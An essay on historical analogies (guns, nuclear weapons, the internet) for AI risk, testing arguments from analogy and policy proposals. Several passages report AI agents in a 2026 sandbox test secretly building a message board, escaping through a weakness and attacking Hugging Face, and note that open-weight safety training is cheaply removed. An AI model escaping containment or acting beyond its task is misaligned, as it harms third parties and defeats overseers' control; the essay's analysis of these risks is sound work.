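# Guns, nuclear weapons and the internet as historical analogies for the risks of AI

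## The comparisons made in the AI debate and the terms they use

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on comparisons with earlier technologies, including guns, nuclear weapons and the internet. One of the best-known comparisons is in the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed the statement on 30 May 2023, calling on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

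Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list of signatories. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and they were then the two most cited computer scientists. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who led three of the leading AI companies, also signed. Other signatories had worked on older dangers, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and the climate scientist Alan Robock. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader of Meta had signed. Journalists at the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The question has some merit, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, but it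 hardly applies to a retired disarmament official like Kane.

The signatories claimed equal priority for the risk from AI. They gave no probability of extinction and described no route to it, so a person could sign while believing that AI works like neither a bomb nor a virus. The Center went further and made a claim about the size of the danger in the heading of its press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. He added that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI required the same effort.

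Critics have attacked this stronger version. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that AI does not resemble the sudden and extreme effects of a nuclear launch, and that people who equate the two risk repeating the all-or-nothing thinking of the nuclear arms race. This counts against the claim that AI and nuclear weapons cause harm in similar ways, but not against the claim about priorities alone, because two dangers can deserve the same attention even if they unfold quite differently.

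An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, the extreme case, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Politicians more often use the looser phrase "existential threat", which has several competing definitions.

### Three kinds of danger

People who compare AI with an earlier technology may have different dangers in mind. One is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm and the system does roughly what its user wants. Amodei warned the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI could help bioterrorists create biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. This danger depends on how many people have bad intentions and how much an AI system adds to what they could already do.

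Amodei's other warning was about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. Altman described the same fear to the Council. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"* quotes him as warning that AI might move so fast that people could no longer "intervene when needed". A real case, though far less serious than extinction, had occurred that July, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet access. According to Rebecca Gibbons in the security magazine War on the Rocks, the agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found a weakness that let them out. Without being asked to attack anyone, they then attacked the company Hugging Face to get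 information they needed for their task.

The remaining danger is competition that erodes caution. A company or a state might prefer that everyone slow down and test more, but if it slows down alone, it loses ground to its rivals without making the world much safer. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applies this reasoning both to rival firms and to the United States and China, arguing that each must assume the other could cheat, so each keeps racing. Bengio rejects the idea that the race is inevitable. He told the Security Council that it "is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it. Whether or not the race is inevitable, competition is dangerous mainly because it makes the other dangers more likely, since a developer in a hurry has less time to find out how people could misuse a model or whether it stays within its limits.

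Some risks do not fit neatly into these categories. Altman's second fear at the Council was that one person, company or country might use the most powerful models to impose its views on everyone else. This would be misuse by the technology's owner, so a policy that only keeps AI away from criminals and terrorists would not address it.

### Three earlier technologies

People compare AI to guns because many people own guns and each gun does harm at the scale of individuals. An owner may deliberately shoot one or several people, but most never do. An AI system with millions of users raises similar problems of how to keep a useful tool available to the majority while stopping the few who would use it to harm someone, and how to divide the blame between the maker, the seller and the user. The comparison is therefore mostly about misuse.

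Only nine states have nuclear weapons and, unlike a gun, a single one can destroy a city. People compare AI to nuclear weapons partly because of the scale of the harm and partly because of their history, in which two hostile powers raced each other and also negotiated limits. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and an advanced AI model requires specialised chips, so in both cases a government can try to control a physical input that few actors possess. This similarity has led to proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

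The internet analogy appeals to people who expect AI to be used everywhere. Shops, hospitals, armies and schoolchildren all use the internet, which grew under light regulation, at least in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services there from liability for what their users post. Some people think the internet flourished because of this light regulation, while others see it as a mistake to avoid with AI. The comparison is about how a society should treat a technology whose uses it cannot list in advance, and people can make it without believing that AI could kill anyone.

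None of the three analogies fits loss of control well. A gun may go off by accident and a computer worm may spread further than its author intended, but neither pursues a task. Kluth, who favours nuclear metaphors, concedes that the rivals in Cold War strategy were all humans handling an external technology, and that the metaphors break down once AI models themselves become players.

### How common the comparisons are

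The fullest catalogue is Maas (2023), *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gathered 55 analogies for AI from expert, political and public debate and sorted them into five groups, according to whether they describe

- what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick),
- how it works ("autocomplete on steroids"),
- how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal, a slave),
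- how people use it (as a judge, a weapon, the new electricity), or
- what side effects it has (as a pollutant, for instance).

Maas's list of comparisons includes nuclear weapons under the heading "critical strategic asset", but it has no separate entry for guns or the internet. The closest entry to guns is the general one for weapons, where Maas lists proliferation, traceability and the risk of terror attacks as the civilian concerns. The closest entries to the internet are those for information technology and "generally enabling technology".

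Maas examines how each comparison affects policy. An official who thinks of AI as a nuclear weapon will focus on geopolitics, races between states and proliferation, while one who thinks of it as electricity will focus on industrial change, inequality and the relative value of capital and labour. Terms for the internet also implied different policies. Maas cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who observed that "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew by itself and lies beyond regulation, while "Information Superhighway" implies national funding and federal rules. The American military spoke of "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict like land or sea, a framing that Maas says supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

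A comparison can also determine who is legally liable. If an American court likens a chatbot to a search engine, Section 230 may protect the company behind it from liability for false or unlawful statements, but the company may be liable if the court decides instead that the chatbot creates its own content.

It is harder to say how strong such effects are, but a 2011 experiment that Maas describes suggests they are modest. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. A majority in both groups still favoured law and order, though it was smaller in the "virus" group. Maas's count of comparisons also has a limit. It records how many different comparisons people make, not how often they make them, so a comparison that one essayist tried once counts as much as one that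 ministers repeat every week.

By September 2026, in Gibbons's judgement, the nuclear analogy had "won out over the rest" and become "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. Many of her examples concern the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on it to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Industry leaders make similar comparisons. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Amodei recommends a history of the bomb to his staff and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, one of the physicists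 of the Manhattan Project.

Several such pieces appeared in late September. On 24 September, *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda, set out lessons from the inspection of nuclear arsenals. Two days later, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026), by a retired colonel, made a broader case on a conservative American site. Altman came close to the comparison at the Security Council. He recalled times when rival countries had cooperated "in the face of a powerful new technology" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026), but he did not name the technology.

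None of this measures how common the comparison is. Gibbons gives examples rather than a count, and much of the writing that mentions the bomb does so to object to the comparison. The economic historian Adam Tooze complained on 3 October, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), that people turn to history when they are uncertain and tend to choose a story that ends well. The nuclear arms race fits that description because it was managed. His complaint applies to those who invoke the bomb to show that governments can cope, but less to Musk, who invokes it to alarm people.

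### Dual use, general purpose, frontier, open weight

Much of the disagreement over these comparisons concerns four terms. One is *dual use*, which describes a technology with both peaceful and military or harmful uses. Nuclear fission, which can produce electricity or bombs, is dual use, and so is AI. Klyman and Piliero argue that the two are less alike than the shared term suggests. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can watch for enrichment to that level. AI has no comparable dividing line, because the same system that helps a chemist make a new drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

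A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across the whole economy, such as electricity or the internet. AI is widely considered another, which strengthens the comparison with the internet and weakens the one with nuclear weapons, since very few businesses need plutonium. A government that restricts a general-purpose technology restricts everyone who uses it, including hospitals and accountants, and can expect them to object.

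*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models it refers to soon change. The term is also a metaphor, one of the 55 that Maas lists. A frontier implies both danger and opportunity, and perhaps a territory not yet governed by law.

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero note that users can easily and cheaply remove these safeguards by training the model a little more on their own data. They also observed in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download.

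The difference between these last two terms explains why sensible people can hold opposite views of the same comparison. Someone who pictures a frontier model on guarded servers owned by one of a few companies sees few owners and scarce materials, and thinks of nuclear weapons, while someone who pictures an open-weight model on a stranger's computer sees many unsupervised owners and thinks of guns. Open-weight models may be even harder to control than guns, because a gun manufacturer can count the guns it ships and sometimes recall them, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights can do neither once people have begun to copy the file.

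## How to test an argument from an earlier technology

Someone who compares AI with the bomb may only want to convey alarm. The comparison becomes an argument when they draw a conclusion from it, for instance that an international agency could restrain AI because one has helped restrain the spread of nuclear weapons. An argument from analogy is reasoning that because two things are alike in known respects, they are alike in a further one. In outline, the source case (the bomb) has features A, B and C and outcome Q. The target case (AI) also has A, B and C, so AI will probably have outcome Q or something close to it.

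Good and bad arguments both fit this outline. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so Franklin guessed that it would attract lightning too, and he was right. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they also had living creatures, but nobody has found any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), no one has formulated an acceptable general rule for such inferences. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several tests instead.

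### Likenesses, relations and causes

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Using distinctions John Maynard Keynes drew in 1921, one can sort the rows into known likenesses, known differences and undecided features, which the source has and the target may or may not have. The predicted outcome Q starts among the undecided features. Hesse required a causal connection between the known likenesses and Q, and she rejected any analogy in which the target lacked something essential to how the source worked. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, but by Hesse's standard they had to stop when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

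Counting similarities is a poor way to test an analogy, because the total depends on how finely someone divides up the properties, and an advocate can always add more. This is a problem for John Stuart Mill's view that two things that agree in nine out of ten known properties have a 90% chance of agreeing in the next one. AI and nuclear weapons both cost billions of dollars, alarmed some of the scientists who worked on them and feature in a great many films, but none of these similarities has any bearing on whether an inspector could find a hidden AI project.

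The psychologist Dedre Gentner explains which similarities deserve more weight. In *Analogy* (2025), she defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. For example, voltage drives current through a wire much as pressure drives water through a pipe, though a wire looks nothing like a water pipe. Similarly, comparing a chip factory to a uranium enrichment plant works if the factory plays the same part in production, as a bottleneck that every producer must pass through, even if the two look different.

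People are not good at recalling such cases. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who gave people situations that matched the plots of popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them for a persuasive analogy. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying plot matched. Experts in a field do better at this, but the result is still reason to distrust whichever analogy comes to mind first. The bomb may come to mind because it is another frightening invention, which has little to do with whether the same policies would work.

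Even a shared relation can weaken an argument from analogy if it makes the predicted outcome less likely. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms live on Mars, which is also frozen. But the shared cold counts against this conclusion, because cold makes life harder. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, when it was less like Antarctica but a better place for life.

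The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore requires an arguer first to state how the shared features are connected to Q in the source, and then to show that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. In one of his examples, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To test the guess, Bartha would write out the proof for rectangles and check whether any step is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. Passing this test shows only that the conclusion deserves investigation, not that it is probably true.

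John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general scheme can test analogies. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) examines his view that each good analogy depends on a particular fact about the cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that the moon had mountains. His inference was sound because light and shadow behave the same way there as on Earth. Norton's approach is demanding for anyone who argues about AI policy, since they must name the fact that makes the two cases alike and then find evidence for it.

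### A worked example: chips and uranium

Suppose an official says that chips are like uranium, so governments can control them. A version of Hesse's table might look like this.

| Feature | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical object that few can make | Yes | Yes | Known likeness |
| Needed to make the product | Yes, for a uranium bomb | Yes, for a frontier model | Known likeness |
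| Radiation helps inspectors find it | Yes | No | Known difference |
| Product can be copied without more of it | No | Yes | Known difference |
| Will remain necessary | Yes | Unknown | Undecided |
| Controls slow the spread of the product | Yes | Unknown | Predicted outcome |

Bartha's test requires the official to explain why controls on uranium worked. A state cannot build a uranium bomb without highly enriched uranium, however good its physicists are, and each additional bomb requires more of it. Controls on the material therefore limit both who can build a bomb and how many they can build.

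The connection is weaker for chips. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge both differences in the table, although they favour controls on chips. The lack of radiation only makes inspection harder, but copying breaks the link between the input and the product. Once a developer releases a model's weights, or a thief steals them, other people can use the model without the chips that trained it. They still need some chips to run it, but usually far fewer.

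The official's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that controls on chips might limit who can train frontier models. It gives much less reason to think that the controls would limit who can use a model after its release. The analogy also matters less once the official has stated the general principle, that a government can slow the spread of a product if each copy requires a scarce and detectable input. Anyone can then check directly whether the principle applies to chips, and uranium is just one case in which it held.

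### What decision makers do with analogies

Officials rarely reason this carefully. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 decisions to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam and to send large numbers of American ground troops to the South. Johnson and his advisers talked about the Munich agreement of 1938, the Korean War and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954. Khong wanted to know whether these comparisons had influenced the decisions or only helped to justify them to others.

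He concluded that the analogies had influenced the decisions, and that Korea mattered most. Munich could explain why Johnson intervened, since its usual lesson is that aggressors must be stopped early, but it could not explain why he rejected the heavier attacks that some of his generals wanted. Korea could explain both. The United States had saved South Korea from a communist invasion, but China had entered the war when American troops advanced towards its border. An official who had Korea in mind would favour intervening, but gradually.

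George Ball, the under-secretary of state, pointed out at the time that in Korea the United States had a UN mandate, a fairly stable allied government and a clear invasion to repel, whereas in South Vietnam a weak government faced an insurgency. This is the kind of objection to look for under Bartha's test, because the success in Korea had depended on those conditions. Ball lost the argument, and Khong's psychological explanation is that policymakers tend to choose analogies for their surface likeness and then hold on to them despite contrary evidence.

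Khong called this use of history "analogical explanation". According to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, it has the same logical structure and weaknesses whether someone is choosing where to take a date or deciding whether to invade Iraq. But it is hard to prove from documents that an analogy changed anyone's mind. An adviser may have mentioned Korea because he believed in the comparison or because he thought it would persuade the president. Vennesson, He and Adam note in *Getting Inside the Head of War Leaders* that political scientists still struggle to establish how leaders think when they make real decisions. Vietnam itself later became an analogy, and Jeffrey Record has examined how American leaders came to rely too heavily on it and on Munich.

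Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, proposed a simple method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before discussing what to do, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then, for every analogy anyone has raised, they should list how it resembles the present and how it differs. One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976, when a soldier died at an American army base and officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a paralysing nerve disorder. By then, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. A list of differences from 1918 would have included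 the fact that nobody had found the virus spreading beyond the base.

The lists are easy to make, and they make people think before they accept an analogy, but they do not show which differences matter, and the people who write them may be biased. In June 1965 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memo that compared the American position in Vietnam with the French one in 1954. He found many differences, and they supported the policy he already favoured. When one side of a policy debate relies on an analogy, it would be safer to have the other side list the differences.

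### Do analogies need close likeness?

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, offers the most thorough defence of the nuclear comparison. She searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for works in English that combined artificial intelligence with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, and ended up with 43. She sorted them into four problem areas:

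- the early development of a transformative technology, with most attention to the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the failure of the first plans for international control,
- international security and strategy, including races and deterrence,
- international institutions and agreements, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a frequent model, and
- domestic safety regulation, where the source case is usually the nuclear power industry rather than the bomb.

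The works on domestic regulation are the most optimistic. Some recommend, for example, requiring AI developers to show in advance that certain risks fall below a set threshold, as nuclear plant operators must.

Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and works that made no explicit recommendations for AI. A brief argument that nuclear history offers no lessons for AI would probably have been excluded on both grounds. Her review is therefore a good guide to how researchers use the comparison, but it gives little evidence of how many reject it.

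Hatz's main finding is a reply to critics such as Klyman and Piliero, who think AI and nuclear weapons differ too much for the analogy to be useful. She answers that researchers also use it for vocabulary, warnings and bolder policy options, none of which requires as close a likeness as copying a nuclear policy directly would. This describes the literature fairly, but the three uses differ in how much evidence they provide about what will happen with AI.

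Borrowing a term from an earlier technology provides no evidence about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state refrains from seeking dominance in AI because its rivals could sabotage its computing infrastructure. The borrowed idea helps people ask good questions, such as whether rivals would notice the attempt in time, but it does not answer them. A reader who is reassured by the name because nuclear deterrence has held so far is making a prediction by analogy, which depends on the two situations being alike in the relevant ways.

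Bolder options are evidence only of what governments are willing to discuss. After the Second World War, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Someone who wants an equally ambitious policy for AI can reasonably cite the plan to show that a great power can seriously propose one. It does not show that such a policy would succeed, and the Baruch Plan failed.

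History may also help people imagine unfamiliar futures, but the evidence for this is thin. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at which 12 participants discussed two hopeful scenarios for 2045 alongside three historical case studies. The organisers thought the history had widened the discussion, but they recommended designing future workshops to measure whether it does.

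Hatz's defence is weaker for warnings, because a warning is a prediction and has to meet the same standard as an optimistic one. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups in her review, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and infers that an AI project with similar security would also leak. Both arguments have the standard form, with failure as the outcome Q. They depend on rivals having similar motives and, in Ord's case, similar opportunities to spy, but not on AI resembling a bomb in most respects.

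A single failure is more informative when someone has made a sweeping claim. For example, the Manhattan Project is enough to disprove the claim that strict secrecy always keeps a technology from rivals. Hatz also considers it a useful warning when researchers find that a nuclear policy would not suit AI, as many have concluded about copying the IAEA. Such a warning is based on the differences between nuclear technology and AI, so it doesn't require them to be alike. But the finding rules out only a copy of the IAEA, and some other kind of agency might still succeed.

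Another problem with all of these arguments, as several of the researchers in Hatz's review admit, is that the nuclear age happened only once. Nobody can rerun it to find out whether the Baruch Plan would have passed with less secrecy or better diplomacy, so the warning depends on an uncertain explanation for the plan's failure.

### Comparing several technologies at once

One way to avoid relying on a single case is to compare several. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares how governments and scientists managed four technologies. A table in the report summarises the features most relevant to governing them, but it does not include AI.

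| Technology | Risky? | Dual use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Physical assets to control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer matches these technologies to three possible futures. He thinks nuclear governance is a useful model if AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI poses little danger, he would look to the internet, where private bodies set most of the standards.

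The hardest case is AI that is both dangerous and easy to develop. For this case, Vermeer recommends learning from genetic engineering. In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments until about 140 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on how to continue safely. He warns against the American approach to encryption, in which the government treated encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users obtained strong encryption anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign competitors.

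A one-word entry in such a table can depend heavily on the period it describes. The internet gets a "No" for risk because its founders foresaw no serious danger to safety or national security, although Vermeer acknowledges that such concerns came later, including about critical infrastructure. The entry for genetic engineering describes policies at the time of Asilomar, according to a note to the table. Someone who filled in the table for today's internet and biotechnology would probably change both entries, and the kind of AI that most resembled the internet would then no longer be the harmless one.

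Some of what Vermeer wrote about AI is also out of date. He wrote, citing a 2018 paper, that AI and nuclear technology both have an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise. This is still true of training a frontier model but not of obtaining a capable one. Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that models spread cheaply once their weights are public. AI therefore fits both Vermeer's expensive future and his accessible future, depending on the model.

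Vermeer also wrote that peaceful, commercial uses had dominated discussion of AI. That was a reasonable summary in 2024, but since then an American energy secretary has spoken of a second Manhattan Project and the heads of AI companies have warned the Security Council about AI. The government actions he cited included President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

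Vermeer's judgement that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear ones is only partly out of date. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a documented case of AI agents acting outside their instructions, and its victim and method are known, but it does not show how such an event could lead to a catastrophe. The attack also affects his view that pauses in AI research were unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. He noted that even many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause had ignored it, but added that an incident that made the public aware of catastrophic risks might change the outcome. The failure of the 2023 call is therefore weaker evidence about pauses now than when he wrote.

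Other judgements have held up better. The end products of AI development are still digital, which makes them harder for governments to control than physical goods. Hatz, writing a year after Vermeer, still reported no global consensus on the risks.

Vermeer concludes that AI is like all four technologies and none of them. Makrehchi also uses several analogies, comparing AI to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects and to earlier computing for its patterns of adoption. Several analogies can strengthen an argument if they support the same conclusion, but Makrehchi's support different ones. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution, for example, doesn't strengthen his case for catastrophic risk.

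### Five questions for guns, nuclear weapons and the internet

Vermeer's criteria need some changes before they can be applied to guns, nuclear weapons and the internet. Dual use does little to distinguish technologies, since three of his four technologies have it, and his table omits how quickly people notice harm and whether a technology can act by itself. The five questions below cover the features that arguments from guns, nuclear weapons and the internet most often depend on.

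*How bad is the worst single event?* A person with a gun can kill dozens of people, and one nuclear weapon can kill hundreds of thousands. The worst computer worms have disrupted hospitals and ports in several countries at once, but nobody has traced a comparable number of deaths to any of them. The answer matters because a society can learn from its mistakes only if it survives them and can still change its rules.

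The size of the worst event means little unless we also know how many people can cause it. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, while hundreds of millions of people have guns. Suppose that each of N people independently has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the chance is about 0.0009% with nine people and about 63% with a million. Real people differ and influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a technology can become far more dangerous as it spreads, even if its users become no more malicious.

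*Is there a scarce physical input?* Nuclear weapons need fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium). Guns have no real equivalent, because steel is widely available and a competent machinist can make a working firearm. The internet depends on cables and servers, through which governments have exerted some control, but a person needs only an ordinary computer to write harmful software.

*Is harm visible in time to correct it?* Vermeer describes the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot yet see its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to change. Harm from shootings is visible at once, and a legislature can respond, though it may choose not to. Harm from a nuclear war would also be visible at once, but too late for any correction to help the victims. Harm from software can stay hidden for decades. American restrictions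 on encryption encouraged developers to build deliberately weak options into their standards, and security researchers were still finding the resulting vulnerabilities in 2015 and 2023.

*Can the technology act without a user?* Unlike guns, nuclear weapons and computer worms, the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued tasks and devised new ways to complete them. In Hesse's table, this would be a known difference between AI and all three technologies. Any argument whose conclusion depends on a person deciding when to do harm would therefore fail.

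## Guns: widely held weapons and the claim that tools are neutral

According to the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, civilians held about 857 million of the world's roughly one billion firearms at the end of 2017, including 393 million in the United States. People in the AI debate have reused several American arguments about guns almost unchanged. They argue that a tool is neutral, that a society is safer when its law-abiding members are armed, and that a manufacturer is not to blame for what its customers do.

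### People do the harm, so regulate people

The neutrality argument is best known from the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". Its supporters reason that a tool has no intentions, so someone must decide to do harm with it, and the law should act on that person. The argument also depends on an often unstated premise that a person who wants to do harm will find another way if the tool is unavailable. Supporters conclude that governments should deter and punish bad users and not restrict the tool.

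Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, similarly described AI as a computer program "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". Some critics of AI companies also think that people are the main danger. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement, argues that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" using AI is likely to do much sooner. Someone who accepts this can still want rules for AI if they would make the rogue human less dangerous.

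Whether they would depends on the unstated premise, which researchers have tested for guns. Firearms killed about 251,000 people in 2016, not counting deaths in war, according to a 2018 study in the medical journal JAMA by the Global Burden of Disease project. Homicides made up 64% of the total, suicides 27% and accidents 9%. Half of the deaths were in six countries: Brazil, the United States, Mexico, Colombia, Venezuela and Guatemala. The United States is unusual in that most of its gun deaths are suicides (about 58% of nearly 47,000 in 2023).

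The evidence that availability matters is strongest for suicide. About nine in ten suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with fewer than one in ten attempts overall, so a person who has no gun is more likely to survive even if they try something else. A 2020 study of 26 million Californians by David Studdert and colleagues found that men who owned handguns died by suicide at more than three times the rate of men who did not, and women who owned them at about seven times the rate of other women. Gun owners may differ from other people in ways the researchers could not measure, so a policy change in Israel is a better test. In 2006 the Israeli army stopped many soldiers from taking their rifles home at weekends. Suicides among soldiers fell by about 40%, mostly at weekends, while the weekday rate barely changed.

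The evidence on homicide is less clear. In 2014 Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that people with access to a gun had about twice the odds of being murdered, but some of them may have bought the gun because they were already in danger. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles after a massacre in 1996 and bought back about 650,000 guns. Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the ban and none in the 20 years after it. They could not say whether the ban had reduced gun deaths as a whole, because suicides and homicides without guns had fallen even faster than those with guns. Australia has had some mass shootings since then, including one at Bondi Beach in Sydney in 2025.

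These results are enough to reject the premise that people who lack one weapon will find another that is just as deadly. They do not show that every restriction on guns works, or that the same is true of AI. Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, connects guns to AI through what he calls friction. Handguns are available all over the world, but shops do not sell them beside the sweets, because an obstacle between an impulse and an act gives people time to reconsider. He wants popular AI models to refuse to help with violence for the same reason, even though other models will help. He also wants everyone to have open models as good as any closed one, so his argument is about what popular models do by default, not who may own a model.

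Specialists who assess threats of violence told Mother Jones (*Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026) that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use does for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts to action. Their opinion rests on relevant experience, but it is drawn from particular cases, and nobody has yet run the equivalent of the Israeli test for chatbots.

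The premise that someone must decide to do harm fails for AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, and a law that punished only malicious users would have applied to no one. In *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, writes of this kind of system, "That's not a tool; it's an agent." A defender of neutrality could correctly answer that people still built the agents, chose the test and left a weakness in the sandbox. But that makes the developer responsible, and the neutrality argument was meant to direct the law at users.

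### Wide access as protection

Many gun owners would give a different reason for not restricting guns: guns protect people. Dylan Dean applied this reasoning to AI in *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, published in September 2023 by American Thinker, a conservative website. Dean rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He argues that two countries that fire nuclear weapons at each other both lose, because neither can disable the other's missiles in time, so safety depends on keeping the weapons in a few rational hands. With guns, he argues, the best answer to a mass shooter is another armed person, whether a civilian or a police officer. He warns of tyranny if only the state has guns and plunder if only criminals do.

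Dean thinks intelligence, like guns, can protect people against those with more power. A defendant without legal training is at a disadvantage against a prosecutor, so the US Constitution guarantees the defendant a lawyer. Dean argues that an AI system could similarly help a person defend themselves against a company or government that has one. He concludes that governments should avoid regulating open models, because regulation would leave a few large companies in control of AI.

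*OSD 384*, a gun-rights newsletter from Open Source Defense, makes the case on constitutional grounds while accepting that AI is dangerous. Advocates of free technology usually appeal to the First Amendment, which protects speech, but the newsletter prefers the Second, which protects the right to bear arms, because it reads the Second as endorsing the spread of dangerous technology. One reader commented that open-weight models, which run on people's own computers, might survive regulation as strong encryption did, because nobody could stop them.

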